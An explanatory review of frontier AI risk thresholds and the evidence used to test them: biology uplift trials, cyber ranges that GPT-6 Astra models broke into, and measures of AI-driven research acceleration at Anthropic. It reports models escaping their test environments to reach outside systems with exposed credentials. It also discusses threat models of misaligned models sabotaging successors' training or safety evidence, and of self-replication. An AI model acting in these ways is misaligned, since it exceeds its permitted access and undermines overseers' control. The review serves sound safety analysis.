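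Still, the reanalysis weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. They also found that the 2025 models did much worse on poorly written questions, the kind beginners tend to ask. They think later trials could find more uplift, and repeating the trial with current models would test this.

A related dispute concerns tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that people often confuse two kinds: routine skills, which take weeks or months to learn, and expert judgment, which takes years. They think the simplest path to misuse requires only routine skills. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet group completed the first core task, which specialists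 had expected to be hard without a teacher, but only 7 percent of the group completed all three core tasks.

Some of those failures may have been due to a lack of time. The 39 sessions add up to 156 hours, about four weeks of full-time work, whereas Anthropic's 2025 threshold assumed an attacker with up to a year. But the trial left out some of the hardest parts of a real attempt. Participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one continuous process, and some tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

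The commentary for METR suggests that trials may also underestimate AI because people are slow to learn how to use it. For example, forty percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants who used the models more, or uploaded more pictures, did better on the first core task. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

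Trials from the second half of 2026 have not settled the question. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November, the AI company Reflection compared ten novices using its model Beam with ten using another model on a planning task. Most of the novices scored zero, so the trial gives little evidence of which model helps more. Reflection's laboratory trials were still at an early stage.

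Trials that finish after a release are a particular problem for Beam, because Reflection publishes the model's weights. The commentary for METR proposes large trials about twice a year, with companies relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial then finds more uplift than expected, a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it hosts, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

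Some testers have begun to evaluate models without human participants. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself. If models learn to run real laboratory equipment, a beginner's lack of manual skill will matter less, and trials like Active Site's will miss part of the danger.

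### People with more training

The novices in these trials differ somewhat from the people the thresholds describe, such as Anthropic's example of someone with a science degree. Most of Active Site's participants were still undergraduates, and Amazon excluded anyone who had completed a biology degree from its biological domain. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with university-level training in biology may gain more from AI than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and evaluate the answers. Specialists would mainly gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting.

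Gupta and colleagues left out more skilled people, reasoning that they could already plan such an attack. This is reasonable for specialists but less convincing for recent graduates, who know the vocabulary but may never have done the work. If graduates gain the most from AI help, results from novices will make a threshold look further away than it is.

Nobody has published a comparable laboratory trial with trained biologists. Anthropic's trials with PhD-level biologists assessed only written work. The commentary for METR urges researchers to start piloting laboratory trials with experts now, but predicts that they will be much harder to run. Experts are harder to recruit than students, success in new research is harder to define, and the work needs closer oversight.

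The lack of such trials matters most for Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which concerns help for capable teams. In April 2026 the threshold still applied to any model that could "significantly help" such teams. Anthropic acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description because they made the teams more productive. It argued that general productivity was not the danger it had in mind and said it would probably revise the wording, which it did the following month.

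In June, Anthropic concluded that a newer model, Mythos 5, did not cross the threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers, which would seem to meet the wording Anthropic had replaced a month earlier. The new wording may well be closer to the real danger, since a team that works faster might still lack the ideas it needs. But no trial has measured how much a faster team adds to the risk.

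Anthropic reached the same conclusion about a later model, Mythos 5.1. In September an outside review by MCNAIR found that most of the case for this conclusion depended on tests run by people. In those tests, the model failed to supply strategic judgment, expert-level ideas or well-calibrated technical guidance. The newest automated test for this threshold that the reviewers knew of dated from May.

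## Cyberattacks: test networks, trials and real attacks

Cyber thresholds are the easiest to check because testers can let a model attack a computer network they own and see whether it gets in. No equivalent test exists for biological weapons. Real cyberattacks are also so frequent that a change could show up within months. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points to major investments in recording these attacks.

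OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7 the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. Less than four weeks later, it could cite working attacks that the model had built. In biology, OpenAI and Anthropic had acted in 2025 without such direct evidence.

### What the thresholds require

OpenAI's High level covers a model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-defended) targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if, given only a general goal, it can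 devise and carry out a complete, novel attack on a hardened target. OpenAI restated both Critical conditions in September.

As worded in September 2025, Google DeepMind's threshold applies when a model gives enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". OpenAI's levels describe what a model can do, so a successful attack on a test network could show that a model had reached the Critical level. To apply its threshold, Google DeepMind would also have to estimate how many people would use the model for such attacks and how much damage they would do.

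Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, so no result on a test network can trigger one, even though an Anthropic model was the first to complete one of the UK government's simulated attacks. The 2025 version described an ability to "significantly enhance or automate" sophisticated, destructive attacks, but Jackson and colleagues list no risk level for it. They note that a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out tiers of cyber risk.

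A few companies have used numbers in their criteria. One of Magic's criteria is a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs for finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure. Meta's threshold includes finding flaws that would take a team of experts a month or more. OpenAI's 2023 draft would have rated a model high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on key tasks, but the company later dropped that figure, and Jackson and colleagues do not know why.

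### Isolated challenges

In the simplest tests, a model has to find or exploit a flaw in a small, self-contained system. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has a set of expert-level challenges that no model could complete before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them.

Astra got a perfect score on a benchmark that tests whether a model can build attacks on known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led tests, it also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks. This is direct evidence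 for the first Critical condition, although a browser and an operating system are not "many" critical systems.

Outside testing by the security firm Irregular also found a large improvement. Irregular gave models challenges on real software and hardware at four levels of difficulty. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 percent with GPT-6 Astra on Easy challenges, from 15 to 30 percent on Medium ones, and from 17 to 39 percent on Hard ones. Neither model solved an Elite challenge.

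Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, so the labels do not match how difficult the challenges are for the models. This is a problem for methods like the SaferAI group's, which depend on ranking tasks by difficulty.

Another way to summarize such tests is a time horizon. This is the length of task a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes human experts. The AI Security Institute estimated a horizon of 16 minutes at 80 percent reliability for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. The institute limits how much text a model can process on each task to keep results comparable over time, and it acknowledges that this limit leads it to understate what the best models can do.

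In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 each year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that three months later the estimate was 4.7 months, which is almost sixfold growth a year, and that newer models then improved faster still. Like the forecasters in the virology survey, the institute's specialists had underestimated the pace.

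Isolated challenges leave out much of what makes an attack hard. In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) described them as too simple and unrealistic, and said they did little to represent defenders' monitoring. A real attack can involve dozens of steps across many machines, and an attacker who fails at one step has to find another way. UK AISI therefore began building whole simulated networks, which it calls cyber ranges.

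### The institute's hardest network

One of the earlier networks, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company. The institute thinks the attack would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average.

The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), the institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Earlier networks contained a weak route for models to find, but the builders of Zero Energy did not plant one, so a model had to discover its own.

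The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gave these results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Runs in which it broke through | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The network had taken five months to build, and the institute had expected it to remain difficult for some time, but both Astra models beat it the first time the institute used it.

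Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the conditions, which limit what follows from the result:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the runs measured ability rather than what a member of the public could get the models to do.
- The network had automated security controls, but no security team was watching for intruders and responding.
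- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute had intended. They had no login details, but in effect they began as an attacker who already had a foothold.
- The network was smaller than most companies' networks and had no cloud systems or real users. This left fewer ways in, but also less to search through.
- The models had no internet access.

Some of these conditions made the task harder, and the institute describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". It also thinks GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time or different instructions.

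The institute says the results support OpenAI's Critical rating because they meet the second of OpenAI's two conditions. Given only a general goal, the models devised and carried out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish. They treated the network as a research problem, testing hypotheses and building or repairing their own tools. The institute had not seen this behavior in its networks before.

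There is strong evidence that the attacks were novel, since nobody had planted a route, but weaker evidence that they were complete, because of the setup error. An attack that starts with a foothold leaves out the step of gaining one. In its next version, the institute plans to test gaining a foothold and attacking from one separately, with one starting point outside the network and one inside. OpenAI's definition does not specify whether a "hardened" target must have a security team, so whether this target qualifies depends on how the word is read. The rating does not depend on this test alone, since either condition is enough and OpenAI had its own evidence for the first.

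GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, so it is reliable on this network. Its true success rate there is probably at least 74 percent, by a standard calculation. But twelve runs on one network are weak evidence of how it would do on twelve different networks, and all of the runs had the same setup error.

### Trials with people

Test networks show what a model can do by itself, but some thresholds concern what a person can do with it. Amazon's threshold refers to a moderately skilled attacker, and one of Microsoft's refers to a low-skilled one. Testing these thresholds directly requires an uplift study.

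Meta ran an early trial in 2024 with 62 of its own employees, half of them experienced in offensive security. They tried one hacking challenge with only the internet and then a similar one with Llama 3 as well. The model gave neither half a significant advantage, even though everyone had practice from the first challenge. Llama 3 is far weaker than current models, so the result is weak evidence about them.

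Such trials are easier to run than those in biology because both groups can attack copies of the same isolated network and nobody needs a laboratory. The trials could also be small if current models help as much as the network tests suggest. If 5 percent of novices broke in without a model and 50 percent with one, a trial would need about 12 people in each group. This estimate uses the same formula for statistical power as the biology trials, which is only approximate for groups this small.

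When a model can carry out a whole attack from a general goal, the user's technical skill matters less. A trial would still show whether novices choose workable targets and know what to do once they are inside. It would also provide the human baseline that a threshold like Magic's requires. Zero Energy took five months to build, but that doesn't tell us how long skilled people would need to break into it. Without that figure, we can't tell how far $168 is below the usual cost.

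### Attacks outside the laboratory

Real attacks show how people use models outside tests. Jackson and colleagues summarize two cases that Anthropic investigated. In early 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent in a data extortion campaign against 17 organizations in one month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in an espionage campaign.

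These cases suggest that AI had given attackers substantial help well before any model reached the Critical level. But there is no comparison group, so it is unclear how many organizations the criminal would have attacked without AI. A company's threat reports also cover only the attackers it catches using its own models.

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes the US and the UK, warned that AI could transform cyberattack and defense within months. At first, the only large change observed was in defense. In September, Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates, but that nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said that the Linux kernel project, which maintains the core of a widely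 used operating system, had alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month. Experts had still not seen a comparable rise in exploitation, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

These fears were tested in October, when critical flaws became known in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. Many people expected mass attacks, but none had been reported by late October. That is mildly reassuring about how quickly defenders can respond, but only a few days had passed, and victims often discover attacks late.

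Three weeks after its early November warning, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) wrote in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that organizations in several sectors had reported attackers using automated tools designed for security testing. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to attack the European Commission in October. The tools are fast, thorough and cheap, largely because attackers can run them on capable open models or buy access to other models from illegal resellers.

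The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved were new and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. The tools are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future versions may not be. This makes the lack of a security team in Zero Energy more important, because an attentive team might have stopped an intruder that the automated controls let through.

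AI models have also broken into real systems without a malicious user. During security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached systems outside their tests, usually by basic means such as reusing exposed login details.

The NCSC's account is better evidence about OpenAI's High level than about its Critical level. The High level concerns removing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, which is roughly what the agency describes. The Critical level concerns unknown flaws and novel attacks on hardened targets, which the reported incidents did not require.

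In January, Jackson and colleagues criticized thresholds for focusing too much on novel abilities and overlooking the gradual improvement of common attacks. The November reports support that criticism. But Jackson and colleagues had also described the automated compromise of a fully patched, well-protected company as unlikely and said it would require several further advances. Eleven months later, two models had broken into a hardened simulated network in every completed run.

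### From ability to harm

A model's abilities increase harm only if attackers get access to the model and use it faster than defenders do. Companies can restrict their own models, but open models, whose weights anyone can download, have no such protection. In 2025 the AI Security Institute found that open models were 6 to 10 months behind the best models in cyber tests, and by early 2026 the gap had narrowed. If a delay of 6 to 10 months applied to GPT-6 Astra, open models would match it between about March and July 2027. The institute cautions that its results do not predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps in ability.

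Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute used several frontier models to look for flaws in a test version of its own research platform. It found and fixed several, including one that would have let an intruder impersonate other users. Attackers cannot use a flaw that has already been fixed, so the same ability can reduce harm as well as increase it.

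David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects attackers to benefit more in the short term because defenders cannot yet rely on AI systems that act by themselves. This seems plausible, since an attacker whose tool fails can try again, but a defender's tool can harm the organization it is meant to protect by shutting down the wrong system. Attackers also have an advantage because fixes help only those who install them.

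Low cost may matter more than a higher chance of success. At the median costs in the Zero Energy test, $100,000 would pay for about 230 runs of GPT-6 Astra or almost 600 of GPT-6.2 Astra. An attacker with that budget could target many organizations that were once too small to be worth the effort. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) similarly concludes that AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

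Counting AI-assisted attacks will not by itself show whether AI has increased harm. If criminals who used to work by hand switch to AI tools, AI-assisted attacks will rise while the total number of attacks stays the same. Investigators may also be unable to tell whether AI was involved, and they will more often recognize tools that leave obvious traces. Reports can rise only because organizations have started looking for AI. Measuring total losses avoids some of these problems, but losses also depend on how many criminal groups are active, how willing victims are to pay, and how many organizations install updates.

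A more informative test would compare types of attack that AI should affect differently. If AI is driving the increase, attacks that search many systems for known weaknesses should grow faster than attacks that depend on bribing an employee. The time between when a flaw is published and when it is first exploited should also shrink, most of all for flaws that used to take specialists a long time to exploit.

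Data on ordinary attacks can show whether AI makes common crimes more frequent or more costly, but even good data would be much weaker evidence of whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If all 17 victims of the 2025 extortion campaign had paid the highest ransom demanded, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than a ten-thousandth of the economic damage that OpenAI counts as severe. For catastrophic harm, cyber thresholds depend on expert judgment almost as much as biological ones do.

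### Combining the evidence in a Bayesian network

Jackson and colleagues propose combining test results, incident records and expert opinion in a Bayesian network. This is a diagram whose nodes represent quantities such as a model's ability, the quality of a target's defenses and the success of an attack. Arrows show which nodes influence which. Each node has several possible states, and the modeler specifies how likely each state is, given the states of the nodes that influence it. New evidence about one node then changes the probabilities of the others.

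In a small invented example, experts think there is a 30 percent chance that a model can break into hardened networks by itself. A model with this ability would pass a test like Zero Energy 90 percent of the time, and a model without it 5 percent of the time. Real attacks would succeed 35 percent of the time with the ability and 3 percent without it. Before the test, the chance that an attack succeeds is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 3, or about 13 percent. If the model passes, the probability that it has the ability becomes

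(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

and the chance that an attack succeeds rises to about 31 percent.

Suppose the testers then discover a setup error that would let a model without the ability pass half the time. The probability that the model has the ability falls to 44 percent, and the chance that an attack succeeds falls to 17 percent. Repeating the test would not help much, because the error would affect every run.

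Modelers can add expert opinion to the network as if it were data. If an expert estimates a success rate of 20 percent and the modeler gives that estimate the weight of ten cases, it counts as two successes in ten. If records later show 12 successes in 40 real cases, the combined estimate is 14 in 50, or 28 percent. The expert's estimate has less influence as more cases are added. Modelers can also use the network to infer the likely causes of a rise in successful attacks, and they can change one node at a time to see which defense would reduce the risk most.

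The method has serious limits, many of which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. Networks often reduce each step to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Someone has to keep revising the structure as attackers change their methods. Data on AI-enabled incidents are scarce, and industry reports may exaggerate threats to increase demand for security products. Jackson and colleagues suggest validating a network by checking whether it would have predicted events such as the two 2025 campaigns from earlier data, but a network could get two cases right by luck.

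In the invented example, the test gives good evidence about the model's ability, but the final figure depends on a guess about how often real attacks would succeed. If real attacks using that ability would succeed 10 percent of the time instead of 35 percent, passing the test would put the chance of success at 9 percent instead of 31 percent. A Bayesian network makes such a guess visible and easy to replace. That is better than hiding it in a word like "significant", but someone still has to collect the data to replace it.

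### The drifting baseline

Jackson and colleagues share the Frontier Model Forum's concern about baselines that move with each new model, and warn that a company can come to treat growing danger as normal progress. Suppose a company considers a doubling of attackers' success significant, and each new model makes attackers 1.3 times as successful as the last one did. No model crosses the threshold when compared with the one before it, but after six releases attackers succeed almost five times as often as they did at the start.

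How much GPT-6.2 Astra improved in the Zero Energy results depends on which model it is compared with. It succeeded in every run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, never succeeded. Its only improvements over GPT-6 Astra were in speed and cost.

A reasonable argument for comparing a model with what is already available is that withholding it prevents little harm if attackers can easily get an equally capable model elsewhere. That comparison helps a company decide whether to release a particular model, but the company needs a fixed baseline to judge whether the total danger has become too great.

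OpenAI's Critical level for cyber avoids the problem by describing an ability without comparing it with anything. Its meaning could still change in the other direction, because "hardened" depends on how good defenses are at the time. If defenders use AI to close the kinds of gaps that the Astra models found, a model that could break into the hardened networks of 2026 might fail against those of 2028.

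## Autonomy and automated AI research: measuring acceleration

Testers can find out within days whether a model can break into a test network, but they have nothing comparable for automated AI research, because the main danger is a change in how fast a whole company improves its models, and no single test measures that. Companies have also found this threshold hard to define. Anthropic changed its own in five of its eight policy revisions since 2023.

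### From self-copying models to faster research

Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model was capable of autonomous replication and adaptation. Such a model could copy itself to other computers, keep itself running and get around obstacles without human help. In October 2024 the company downgraded this threshold to a checkpoint, which prompts more testing and faster preparation but does not automatically require new safeguards. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about potential threats, and that it came to believe models with those abilities would not need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic thus admitted unusually plainly that a threshold was too low, but it cited no data for its change of mind.

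The 2024 revision also added a threshold for models that could significantly advance AI development. In March 2025 Anthropic split it into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically increase the rate at which AI systems scale up. The February 2026 rewrite went back to a single threshold.

That threshold covers AI systems that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security. Anthropic's examples include energy, robotics and weapons development, but for now it evaluates only AI research, which is easier to assess. The threshold is met if the company's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the company observes or expects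 AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation as a plausible and substantial cause.

The rest of the original concern about autonomy now falls under a separate threshold for misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. It applies when people rely heavily on AI systems that have access to sensitive assets and a moderate ability to act alone and deceptively. Such systems could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects this risk to matter first inside AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety. The threshold therefore depends partly on how people use a model, so the same system might cross it at an AI company but not at an accounting firm.

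### What it means to double the rate of progress

Anthropic's policy explains "double the rate of progress" with an example. In a normal year, a developer might triple its computing power and also find methods that get three times as much out of each unit of it. Its effective scale then grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, so effective scale grows 9 × 9 = 81 times. Doubling the yearly factor from 9 to 18 would make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

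AI that helps with research mostly improves methods, since it cannot quickly add more chips. If computing power still triples each year, better methods have to contribute a factor of 27 instead of 3, which means making three normal years of discoveries in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, extends this reasoning by adding that new methods require experiments as well as researchers, and that experiments require computing power. If labor and experiments matter equally, the rate of discovery rises only with the square root of the speed-up in labor, so tripling that rate would require researchers to work nine times as fast.

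Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in its assessment of Anthropic, thinks the true figure may be about ten, because faster discovery uses up the easy ideas sooner. She calls this estimate very uncertain. The policy also warns that doubling researchers' productivity is different from doubling progress. Under the same assumptions, doubling productivity would speed up overall progress by only about 20 percent.

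Anthropic reworded this part of the threshold in April and July 2026. The April text, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), compared progress with the rate Anthropic would expect if AI contributed little to the research. The July text requires a doubling of that rate and also of the fastest rate Anthropic has observed, over at least three generations of models, without significant help from AI. In April it was enough that the trend "could" lead to even greater acceleration, but in July this had to seem likely. Both July changes make the threshold harder to meet.

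Suppose that without AI assistance, AI progress would now slow to half its former rate because researchers have already made the easier discoveries, and that AI assistance restores the old rate. AI has then doubled progress relative to the rate without it, which would satisfy the April comparison even though the observed rate hasn't changed. In July Anthropic decided that this case should not count, because it wants the threshold to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors faster and faster. If gains from AI only offset a slowdown, progress may well stay steady. The company added that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning hard to make measurable.

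The July wording is easier to check because a company can measure its past progress but cannot observe the progress it would have made without AI. But it would also let a company come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting the acceleration condition. That company's models would have many opportunities for sabotage, and the company would have to rely on the misalignment threshold to identify that risk.

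OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their thresholds differently. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, a model is High if it helps as much as giving every researcher a skilled mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It is Critical if it can act as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time needed in 2024 and sustains this for several months. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework has two levels. One applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. The other applies when a model can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost.

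Anthropic sets its threshold at twice the normal pace, OpenAI sets its highest threshold, Critical, at five times, and Google DeepMind gives no number. In Anthropic's example, twice the normal rate would mean 81-fold growth in a year, and five times would mean about 59,000-fold. A company could therefore be well past Anthropic's threshold and still far from OpenAI's Critical level. The cost conditions also differ. A model that could replace every researcher at four times the price would meet Anthropic's condition but might not meet Google DeepMind's.

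### What the available measures miss

Companies and researchers have tried to measure acceleration using the length of tasks models complete, controlled trials, staff surveys, the amount of code AI writes, and trends in overall test scores.

METR estimates time horizons for software tasks at 50 percent reliability. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the horizon was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In January she had predicted that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

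But the 95 percent range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Time horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, so that range covers roughly two years of progress at the old pace. A measure this imprecise cannot show whether a company has made two years of progress in one. Opus 4.6 could do nearly everything in the test set, which had few very long tasks, and METR had often only estimated how long those would take a person. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

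Even a precise time horizon would describe what a model can do alone, not how much it speeds up a team. A controlled trial comes closer to measuring the speedup. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI (range 2 to 39 percent). By February 2026, METR thought developers probably gained more speed from AI than a year earlier, but its newer data were only very weak evidence of how much more. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

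Such trials may keep getting harder to run, because the people who benefit most from AI have the most reason to refuse to work without it. The trials also measure time spent on single programming tasks. If computing power for experiments is what limits a company's progress, a developer might finish those tasks in half the time while that progress hardly changes.

Surveys are quicker and cover more kinds of work. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument and thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low,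 but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests. It also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

Anthropic later reported a survey in which staff estimated that Mythos had made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research asked what the exact question had been and how long people had spent answering it. Redwood wanted Anthropic either to say what it believed the real speed-up was or to admit that the survey meant little. By November, according to Cotra, staff were informally reporting a gain of about twelvefold, which she notes is close to her own estimate of tenfold. The agreement is not very strong evidence, since her estimate could easily have been half or twice as large.

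People who answer these surveys may also confuse speed with value. An engineer who uses AI to draw ten charts in the time one used to take is ten times as fast at drawing charts, but the gain in value is much smaller if the team needed only one.

Code is easier to count. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers shipped eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged in 2021–2025. Infobae (2026), in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, describes a later securities filing, from October, in which the company also put daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level.

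If AI wrote 90 percent of a fixed amount of code and people spent time only on the rest, each engineer could in theory produce ten times as much. A writer at Redwood Research guessed that the real gain at that share would be less than twofold, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value. A reader replied that this would mean the quality of Anthropic's code had fallen sharply, even though good companies hold developers responsible for what they submit. Line counts can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure the code's value.

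Even if the new code is as good as the old, much more of it may produce only a little more progress. The table below assumes that coding was half of a researcher's work, that AI helps with nothing else, and that each step follows the square-root rule described earlier. It also assumes that computing power keeps growing at its old rate, as in Anthropic's example.

| Rise in code output | Rise in researchers' output | Rise in the rate of discovery | Rise in overall progress |
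|---|---|---|---|
| 8 times | 2.8 times | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 45 times | 6.7 times | 2.6 times | 1.8 times |
| 81 times | 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |

These figures are illustrations, not estimates. Low-value code would make every figure after the first column too high, and AI help with ideas, analysis or experiments would make them too low. But the table shows that a very large rise in code is compatible with a modest acceleration.

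In a September 2026 post, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This measure is closer to what the threshold describes than a count of lines of code, but it uses ratings by Anthropic's own models.

The threshold concerns the pace of progress, and the most direct measure of that is a capability index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, and can compare how fast the score rose before and after AI began helping with research. This comparison works only if a one-point gain represents the same amount of progress at the top of the scale as lower down. The scores also become less reliable as models approach the maximum scores on the benchmarks, and a company that trains its models toward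 those benchmarks will seem to improve faster than it does. Nor can an index show whether a rise came from AI, more computing power or hiring.

### The test case of autumn 2026

In its public Risk Report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a factor above two plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

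METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low. But METR found it plausible that those models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR published a fuller study the same day, after eleven weeks of work inside the company. The study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that since October 2025, AECI had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the scores gave results from 1.1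 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's previous estimate was about 1.7 and that adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9. A reader who looked only at public models could see a single jump when Mythos appeared and an unchanged pace otherwise. One unusually large model could produce such a jump, after which progress would return to the old trend.

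METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors had more influence in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

These figures do not clearly satisfy Anthropic's definition. The definition concerns overall capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. METR's baseline may also not be the fastest extended period without much help from AI. One reason METR gives that the true acceleration could be smaller is that the baseline may have been unusually slow.

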